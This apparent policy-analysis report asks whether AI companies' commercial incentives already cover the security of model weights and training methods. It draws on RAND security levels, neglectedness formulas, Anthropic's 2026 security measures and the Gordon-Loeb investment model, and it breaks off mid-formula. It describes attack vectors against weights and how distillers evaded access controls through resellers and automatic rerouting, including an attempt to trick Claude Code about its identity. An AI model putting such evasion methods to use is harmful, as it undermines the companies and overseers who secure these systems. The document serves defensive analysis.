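# Whether commercial incentives already make AI lab security non-neglected

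## What AI companies have to protect, and what makes a problem neglected

Companies that train advanced AI models have a commercial reason to protect those models from theft. Some funders who care about AI safety conclude that charitable money can add little to lab security (the protection of an AI company's models, methods and systems against theft and tampering), since the companies will pay for it anyway. This report examines whether that conclusion follows.

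Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but still holds that market forces alone won't solve the problem. Whether both can be true depends on what a thief could take, who the thief is, and what "neglected" means, a word people use in several senses, sometimes without noticing.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

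An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of chips, repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly until the outputs are good enough to use. To answer a question, a computer converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into words. This procedure works the same way on anybody's computer, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

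Later work on this subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Both models are long obsolete, but the gap between training and running costs explains why a thief would rather copy a model than train one.

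According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture (the layout that determines which numbers multiply which) and the computing power to run it. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, far too much for one chip, so that computing power means a cluster of chips. In practice the thief also needs engineers who can split the model across the cluster, and software that feeds it requests and lets it use tools. Much of that software is public, and a government or a large company could buy everything else without much trouble. The chips are a real obstacle for a lone hacker, although he could sell the weights or post them online for someone who has the chips.

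A thief can run a stolen model without most of the company's safeguards, because the filters, the account bans and the staff who watch for misuse are all on the company's side. Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. RAND cites two leaks, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024, and treats at least one of them as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best in the world.

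The other thing worth stealing is a company's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods it uses to train better models or run them more cheaply. These include ways of cleaning data, training recipes, and techniques for getting more out of a model after training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

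Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but newer models soon overtake it. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but can then use it to improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have known how to make any language model they trained far more usable.

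Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers and watch for terabytes of data leaving its network. Its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the best can be described briefly. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly every modern language model, could leak through an overheard phone call. They worried most about human sources, including bribery, former employees, and staff who talk too freely at a conference.

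### Who might steal a model, and what would stop them

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some exploit ordinary lapses, such as software that nobody has updated, a password in a leaked file, or a forgotten second copy of the weights on a badly guarded machine. Others require an institution's resources, such as a stockpile of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, an agent who applies for a job at the company, or equipment that reads the signals a computer gives off. The list also includes military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, and some of the dangerous ones are inexpensive. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

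RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 meets all the requirements of SL1 and SL2 and should also stop the weaker attackers.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Effort behind one operation | Example measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everybody's door at once | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with a second proof of identity; a record of who opened what |
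| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider who already has access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme for spotting insider threats |
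| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; chips that protect the weights even during computation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with techniques years ahead of public knowledge | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

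The attacker's budget rises a millionfold from SL1 to SL5, and the dollar figures probably still understate what states can do. A state reuses its tools against many targets, so an additional operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

The claim of protection is also weaker at the highest level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for a working data centre. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a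 top-priority state operation. The upper half of the scale is best read as informed judgment that nobody has yet tested publicly.

Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company worried only about criminals and rivals can leave those eight open without being careless by its own standards. Strong defences against one kind of attack also do not make up for gaps elsewhere. Good protection against hacking will not stop a bribed engineer, or an attacker who finds a less secure copy of the weights. A company can therefore spend heavily on security and still leave a route to its weights open.

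### The neglectedness formula

In ordinary speech, a neglected problem gets less attention than it deserves. Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, uses the word more narrowly. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines neglectedness by how many people or dollars already go towards solving a problem. The fewer there are, the more neglected the problem is, regardless of how much attention it deserves.

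Neglectedness is one of three factors. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the original version around 2013 for the project that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

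The factors, in order, are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is one divided by a field's total spending, which is the fraction by which an extra dollar increases the field's resources. An extra dollar adds one part in ten million to a field with $10 million and one part in a billion to a field with $1 billion, so the larger field counts as a hundred times less neglected.

*Against neglectedness* objects at length that the intermediate terms in this formula cancel. Let u(R) be the good that R dollars do, and u′(R) the good that the next dollar does. Importance is the value U of solving the whole problem, tractability is u′(R) × R ÷ U, and neglectedness is 1/R. Their product is just u′(R), the quantity the formula starts with. This identity holds for any field, so it cannot by itself show that small fields are better places for money.

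Total spending is informative if we also assume diminishing returns. People tend to do the easiest and most useful things first, so later dollars achieve less. Returns are usually assumed to be logarithmic, with u(R) = k × ln R, where k is a constant for the field. The next dollar then does k/R of good. Each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Tractability no longer depends on R, so an analyst who knows roughly how important and how hard a problem is can use its budget to estimate how much good another dollar would do.

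Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why a field might behave like this. Suppose it contains about equal numbers of separate problems that cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million each to solve, and the costlier ones are no more valuable on average. Solving all the problems at each cost level then costs ten times as much as at the level before, for about the same benefit, so total benefit grows roughly logarithmically with spending. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as treating returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. But this is a default for people who know little about a field, and Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail near a field's beginning and end.

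It can fail in other ways too. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a backyard. Each dollar spent on haulage removes about as much as the last, so past spending is no guide to what the next dollar will do. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that a small sum may achieve almost nothing in a field nobody has funded, while a large one would cover the set-up costs. Some work also brings no benefit until it is finished, and lab security is partly like that. If a company closes nineteen of twenty routes to its weights, a thief who can use the twentieth will use it, so the money spent closing that last route may do more than all the money before it. The earlier spending still helps, because each closed route stops attackers who had no other.

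Even where returns diminish, a field's budget may be small for a good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers the extreme case in which all the other funders are well informed and share one's values. They would move money to wherever the next dollar did more good, until it did equally well in every field they funded. Total spending would then be no guide to where to give, and a field with no money would probably be a bad one. The post recommends looking for problems that others underfund because they care less about the results. An AI company may well care less than a charitable funder about the results of security work, since the company loses revenue when a model is stolen, while other people may lose much more.

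An analyst also has to decide whose spending to count in R. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", the work of people deliberately trying to solve the problem, and leaves out the "indirect effort" of groups that may be acting from self-interest. It then lowers the problem's tractability score, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Under that rule, most of the companies' own spending on lab security would not count toward the neglectedness score. An analyst could rate the field very neglected and rather intractable, or crowded and of ordinary tractability, and get about the same answer, but it would be a mistake to leave the companies' spending out of both factors.

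### Three claims in one phrase

So when somebody says that lab security is not neglected, they could mean any of the following:

- Companies already spend a lot of money on it in total.
- The next dollar, whoever provides it, would buy little extra protection.
- If a funder paid, the company would spend that much less of its own money, and the world would end up with the same security as before.

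Only the claim about total spending concerns neglectedness as the formula defines it. The claim about the next dollar concerns the product of all three factors, and the claim about replacement falls outside the formula. The model in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, for instance, assumes that everyone else spends the same amount whatever the new donor does. If others spend less because of the new donor, economists call that crowding out. A grant's additionality is the security that exists only because the funder paid for it. 80,000 Hours does raise the issue, but as a rule of thumb alongside the formula, asking whether markets would solve the problem and whether somebody else would step in.

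A hypothetical company shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. It spends $200 million a year on security, with $120 million going to software updates, login systems and monitoring, and $80 million to guards, staff vetting and a team that responds to break-ins. It has installed hardware that limits how fast data can leave its servers, but it spends nothing on finding out whether a state's engineers could defeat that limit. A funder offers $3 million for an independent laboratory to try.

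The company's total spending is large, but none of it goes to the test the funder is paying for. If the cap has a flaw, the test could expose a hole that the other $200 million does nothing to close. The company had no plans for a test, so the gift can't replace its own spending on one, though the company might use it as an excuse to cut something else. The claim about total spending is therefore true of this company, but the other two claims can both be false.

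Now suppose the company had already budgeted for the same test next year. The test is worth just as much, but the grant only makes it happen some months sooner and saves the company $3 million. Or suppose the funder pays for a second monitoring product that the company would never have bought because it duplicates the first. That grant is fully additional but close to worthless. A good case for funding has to show both that the work is valuable and that nobody else was about to pay for it.

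The formula doesn't work for the budget line with no spending, because it would mean dividing by zero. The sensible fix is to use narrower categories. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for measuring the money behind a particular solution instead of the money behind the problem. Its example is nuclear war, where hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards prevention and only a small fraction of that towards feeding people in the nuclear winter that might follow. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 guide to such back-of-the-envelope calculations, also recommends treating a neglected part of a popular field as a problem in its own right. But the narrower problem must then be given a smaller importance as well as a smaller budget. The $3 million test should be credited only with the value of finding a flaw in one device, not with that of preventing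 every theft of weights.

An approach may be neglected for good reason. A commenter on the post about neglected solutions, who works in biotechnology, warns that there is more reason to suspect this when the field is crowded. Specialists disagree, for example, about caps on outgoing data. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. If the sceptics are right, spending nothing on them is about right for a company.

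## The argument that companies will protect their own property

The objection to funding lab security treats an AI company like any other owner of something valuable. A bank loses money when somebody robs it, so it buys its own vault, and nobody collects donations to help. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A company's weights and algorithmic secrets are among the most valuable things it owns.
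2. Their theft would cost the company dearly.
3. The company knows this and has the means to act on it.
4. It therefore keeps adding protection until the next dollar spent on security would save it less than a dollar in expected losses.
5. Whatever protection is still missing at that point is worth little, or is something a charity couldn't buy either.

The conclusion is that money meant for AI safety does more good elsewhere, for example on research that no company profits from.

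The argument relies on companies wanting to avoid losing money, not on their caring about safety. Companies also know far more than a funder about which machines hold the weights, who can access them and how often attackers try to steal them. A company that discovers a weakness can assign its own engineers to fix it the next morning, whereas a funder has to find someone to do the work, who then has to persuade the company to let them in.

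The first three premises are factual claims, and a good deal of public evidence about them has come out in 2026. The fourth is a claim about economics. The fifth tacitly assumes that a theft would do little harm to anyone but the company. A company stops adding protection when the remaining risk to itself is small, but the risk to others may still be large.

### Who has made the argument

Nobody appears to have published the full argument. Parts of it come up in writing about security careers, usually as a concession by someone who then recommends those careers.

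*AI security*, an 80,000 Hours career profile that urges experienced security people to move into the field, makes the clearest concession to this argument, though only for ordinary security work. It warns that many of the available jobs look more like "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", which it calls useful but "much less neglected". The profile favors a narrower set of problems, those most relevant to preventing catastrophes. An older 80,000 Hours interview introduces Nova DasSarma, who works on security at Anthropic, as someone whose job includes keeping hackers away from "incredibly expensive intellectual property", but adds that the worries aren't purely commercial.

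In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that a security specialist at a leading AI project could do a lot of good, provided that the specialist was better at the work or understood the risks from AI better than whoever would otherwise have had the job. This condition makes sense only if the company would have filled the job anyway.

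Their post also gives some support to the idea that charity can't buy what is missing. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018, without success. Senior people in the industry kept describing a "seller's market", in which the best candidates could choose among jobs paying six or seven figures. A reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than hiring usually is, and that $200 an hour or a little more would buy competent advice on standard problems. The answer was that the post was about people who could think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including attacks by states, and design partly custom defences. Both sides could be right. The market supplies ordinary security to anyone who pays, and the objection best describes that part of the problem.

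People who disagree with the objection mostly don't address it directly. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver surveyed the field for Coefficient Giving and called the work of securing AI against human attackers "highly neglected", apart from red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). She estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced the problems on her list, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. She also listed reasons for rejecting her own conclusion, but didn't include the argument that companies will pay for the work anyway. Her reasons were that a superintelligent AI might get past any protection, the work might be intractable, other parts of AI safety might be smaller and just as important, and better security might increase other risks, such as the concentration of power.

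Chaver's head count covers people working on these problems with existential risk in mind, so it leaves out most of the staff who patch a company's servers and lock its doors. Someone who counts those staff will call the field crowded. Her one comment on commercial demand is that security start-ups may not always help, because there can be a large gap between what customers currently want and SL5 protection.

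A summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* comes closest to a direct reply. It puts most labs at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, which would leave companies with misaligned incentives. This reply accepts the premise that companies spend on protection until more of it stops being profitable, but holds that they will stop too early. The dispute is therefore over the fifth premise.

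### What a company stands to lose

Anthropic offers the best public evidence on the first two premises because it had to publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Earlier that year it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, at close to $1 trillion (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). The share sale raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months and had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*).

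None of these numbers is the price of a set of weights, because investors in Anthropic are also paying for its staff, its customers, its chip contracts and the models it has yet to train. The prospectus describes the cost of training only vaguely, as "weeks or months" and "many millions of dollars". Still, of the things that make the company so valuable, the weights and the methods are the ones a thief could steal, unlike the data centres or the customer base, so the first premise seems sound.

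The prospectus is more specific about how theft would hurt Anthropic. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reviews its statements on China and finds that it describes weights as high-value targets for espionage and theft by states. Anthropic also tells investors that others have tried to copy or reverse-engineer its models and may keep trying. If they succeed, rivals could offer similar products at lower cost, making Anthropic's less distinctive, and the copies might lack its safety controls.

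A theft could also lead the company's own government to act against it. Anthropic warns that failing to keep foreign states away from its technology, or merely seeming to fail, could bring regulatory action and damage its reputation. Such action had recently been expensive for the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer's access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. Zhou doesn't connect that order with any theft. But because the government can suddenly stop a company's sales, the company has a reason to worry about theft even if the thief never sells anything.

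However, companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described such documents as mostly repetitious boilerplate. A warning about theft in those pages shows that the company and its lawyers have thought about the risk, but it doesn't include the probability or cost of a theft, both of which are needed to work out how much security is worth buying.

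Anthropic says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on employees after they join. Constantin (2026) quoted these statements in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, an account of a *Financial Times* investigation into spying on technology companies.

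Executives also have their own jobs to protect. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang's time as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia ended in November 2026, after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. According to the article, China denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board did not think that company secrets had leaked. Executives who followed the story will have noticed that a suspicion of spying was enough to end his tenure.

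### What the companies have done about it

AI companies have been recruiting people who used to work in counterintelligence. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks employment. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

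Some of the recruits are senior. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and the company has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, with members including David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

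Labs have also restricted access to their offices. According to Constantin, OpenAI has installed turnstiles and closed off parts of its premises as "tented spaces", and it keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different entry rules. At Meta, employees outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Insider threats give AI companies a reason to take precautions. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleges that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Researchers took the case as a sign that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

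Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a total security budget, but the hiring figures allow a rough estimate for one small part of it. If Anthropic paid all 33 of its 2026 counterintelligence recruits $500,000, they would cost $16.5 million a year, which is less than 0.05% of its revenue over nine months. The whole security budget must be far larger, since counterintelligence is a small part of security. Still, headlines about half-million-dollar salaries seem to be poor evidence that the company is straining its resources. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to be what limits its security.

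The supply of experienced people may be a tighter limit. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand for them exceeds supply. Supporters of the objection could make more of this shortage, because a charity that pays an experienced counterintelligence officer to work on lab security may be hiring someone a company would otherwise have hired for much the same task.

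Some of the recruitment may not be about protection. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* ("The AI sector's rush for former intelligence people", 2026) links the trend to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which it presents as lifelines while the companies' share values are in danger of falling. A retired general on the board can help with both security and sales. Hiring an investigator to look into staff, or installing a turnstile, is more clearly meant for protection.

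Anthropic's actions in spring 2026 are better evidence that a company will give something up for security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research, wherever necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

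Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it, and required internal services to authenticate each other before communicating. It also extended its monitoring to detect unusual behaviour on its machines as it happened.

This strongly supports the premise that a company can act when it sees a danger. It fits less well with the idea that a company always has the right level of protection. Anthropic says it started because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its own use of AI agents had outgrown the usual ways of controlling access. A supporter of the objection can fairly answer that the threat had changed and the company adjusted within months,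 as the argument predicts. Either way, the company was by its own account falling behind for a period before April, and one such period is enough for a theft to occur.

Anthropic has also delayed work on its main product to improve security. According to the prospectus, it delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of the next model would wait until January, at least six weeks later than planned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) gives weight security and alignment as the reasons. This may be the delay described in the prospectus or a further one.

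The delay is hard to use as evidence for the objection, because the objection is about self-interest and Anthropic says it has other motives. Its directors must weigh a public-benefit purpose and other people's interests alongside those of shareholders. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these duties may conflict with financial performance, and that safety measures may slow its progress compared with its competitors'. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the November decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If he is right about the motive, the most expensive precaution on record is little evidence of what a company would do purely to protect its property.

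All of this evidence concerns the companies' effort rather than the protection it has achieved. The *Financial Times* reported in December that security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five for security, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

### Distillation, where the loss shows up in sales

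If the objection holds anywhere, it should hold for distillation, a kind of copying that produces a cheaper rival. The copier signs up as a customer, sends the model a very large number of questions, and saves the answers, along with the model's written reasoning if it can get it. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers to similar questions. The weights never leave the owner's servers, and the imitation is strongest on whatever the copier chose to ask about.

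In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

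The agencies say that DeepSeek used the material to train its V3 and R1 models, and that its quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi-K3 model. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that it shortens their timelines and cuts their training costs.

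Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in early 2025, before the alleged copying ended. The agencies also inferred from its scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the strategy. But Anthropic also told its investors that others are copying American models, which supports the advisory's basic claim.

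American companies did respond, but the advisory mostly describes how Chinese companies got around their defences. The American companies' terms of use prohibited the copying, and regional restrictions were supposed to keep the Chinese companies out. The Chinese companies bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and their software switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They also checked the quality of the answers in case the owner had started deliberately degrading them.

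The agencies recommended three further steps:

- **Detection:** look for signs such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, or a subscription with far more use than one person could generate.
- **Altered answers:** make subtle changes to the responses that suspected copiers receive, so that the data is worth less to them.
- **Shared intelligence:** compare activity across AI companies, cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread over many of them may look harmless to each one.

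The last recommendation suggests that sharing was still patchy nearly two years after the campaigns began. This may be partly because a company also helps its competitors when it passes on what it has learned about a copier.

Distillation therefore supports the claim that companies defend themselves when they stand to lose sales, but it also shows how much copying can continue despite their defenses. The continued copying doesn't prove that they spent too little, because a company that sells access to a model will rationally tolerate some copying. It can't sell the model's answers without letting customers read them, and stricter checks would annoy innocent customers. The copiers also paid the companies they were copying, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

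Weight theft leaves the owner less evidence than distillation does. Every distillation request passes through the owner's systems, and the rival product eventually goes on sale. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, and a government that steals a model for its own use need never sell anything. The owner may not find out, and may lose no customers even if it does. Preventing weight theft also burdens different people, because tighter controls on weights slow down the company's own researchers.

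Distillation may weaken the commercial case for guarding the weights. If a rival can already make a cheap imitation, it gains only the remaining difference in quality by stealing the original, and the owner loses fewer additional sales to the theft. A government that wants the complete model, without filters or a company monitoring its use, gets much less from an imitation, so its reason to steal the weights stays nearly as strong.

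## How much security a profit-seeking company buys

The fourth premise of the objection is that a company keeps adding protection until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) gave economists their standard way of finding that point. ActiveCyber (2026), a site for security practitioners, still describes their model as a widely applied benchmark for planning security budgets. The model is useful here because it also gives the risk that remains when a sensible company stops spending.

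### When a company stops spending

The model deals with one "information set" at a time, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, reads the term broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, so weights and training methods fit. There are four quantities:

- v is the information's vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection to what it already has.
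- L is the company's loss if an attack succeeds. Gordon and Loeb also multiply it by the chance that anyone attacks at all, but the examples here treat an attack as certain.
- z is the extra money the company spends on security.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has diminishing returns. The probability that an attack succeeds, S, equals v when the company spends nothing. It falls as spending, z, grows, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no amount of money brings it to zero.

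The company expects to lose v × L if it does nothing and S(z, v) × L if it spends z. The net benefit of spending is the difference between the two, minus the money spent:

> net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

If the next dollar would lower the expected loss by $3, spending it leaves the company $2 better off. Later dollars do less, so the saving eventually shrinks to exactly one dollar, and any spending beyond that loses money. Writing S_z for the rate at which S changes as z rises, the company stops where

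> −S_z(z, v) × L = 1

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later overview by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, turns this into a question for managers: how much would another $1 million of security spending save in expected losses? In one of its examples, a maker of household appliances has a 60% chance of a database breach that would cost it $100 million. The first million dollars cuts that chance to 15% and so saves $45 million. The second saves about $8 million, the third $3 million and the fourth $1.4 million. A fifth would save only $0.7 million, so the company stops at $4 million and accepts a 2.4% chance of a breach.

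The company in this example stops adding security before it is perfectly safe, because more safety would cost it more than it gains. L includes only the company's own loss, such as profits on lost sales. The cost z should in principle include everything the company gives up for security, including research speed.

### The 37% ceiling

The model's best-known result concerns how much a company should spend compared with v × L, the loss it would expect if it did nothing. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never more than 1/e of that expected loss, or about 37%, when S has either of these forms:

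> S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1
>
> S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. The best amount to spend is often far below the 37% ceiling. With S = v ÷ (αz + 1), for example, the best amount never exceeds 25% of the company's expected loss.

The formula S = v^(αz + 1) also implies that a company may be right to spend nothing on protecting the secrets most likely to leak. If L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001 per dollar, it should spend only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm that is quietly trying to sell one of its divisions. So many people could let the news slip that even mild secrecy may cost too much. Some algorithmic secrets are similar, since a researcher can give one away in a single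 conversation.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every curve with diminishing returns. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it does for all "log-convex" curves, on which each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same percentage as the dollar before, or a smaller one. *Investing in Cybersecurity* also credits the mathematician Baryshnikov with generalising the result.

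Lelarge's proof starts with z*, the best amount to spend, and p, the chance of a breach after spending it. By the stopping rule, the next dollar lowers p by 1/L, which is a fraction 1/(pL) of p. On a log-convex curve, every earlier dollar cut the chance by at least that fraction, so the starting chance v must have been at least p × e^(z*/(pL)). Let r = z*/(pL), the ratio of spending to the remaining expected loss. Then z* = r × pL, which is at most r × e^(−r) × vL. The maximum of r × e^(−r) is 1/e, at r = 1, so z* can't exceed vL/e.

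For many real defences, each further dollar plausibly cuts the chance of a successful attack by the same percentage as the last dollar or a smaller one. Suppose an attacker has to get past several independent protections, each of which stops a certain fraction of attempts. The chance of getting past them all is the product of the chances of getting past each one, so a company that buys the most effective protection per dollar first will see this pattern.

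The ceiling fails for some other curves. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers a threat that a company can remove completely by spending an amount b. Until spending z reaches b, S = v × (1 − z/b)^k. When k is just above 2, the best spending can approach half of the expected loss. Willemson then drops a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, which lets k approach 1 and the best spending approach the whole expected loss. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk, so a company that finds the first dollar worth spending will also want to spend nearly all the rest. This resembles closing the last few routes to a company's weights, where each closure removes a larger share of the remaining risk.

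There is little evidence about which curve is realistic. In a follow-up, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that found v^(αz + 1) fitted better than v ÷ (αz + 1)^β. The study compared only those two forms, and Willemson considers it weak support for either. Email viruses are also very different from state espionage, so the 37% figure seems a poor guide to how much an AI company should spend to protect its weights.

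### One curve, two losses

The stopping rule is more useful than the ceiling because it shows what happens when a theft also harms people other than the owner. In a hypothetical example, a company's weights have a vulnerability v of 0.5, meaning an attack has an even chance of success. Spending z on security lowers that chance to S = v ÷ (αz + 1), where α is 0.1 per $1 million. A theft would cost the company $2 billion.

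For this curve, the stopping rule gives

> z* = (√(vαL) − 1) ÷ α

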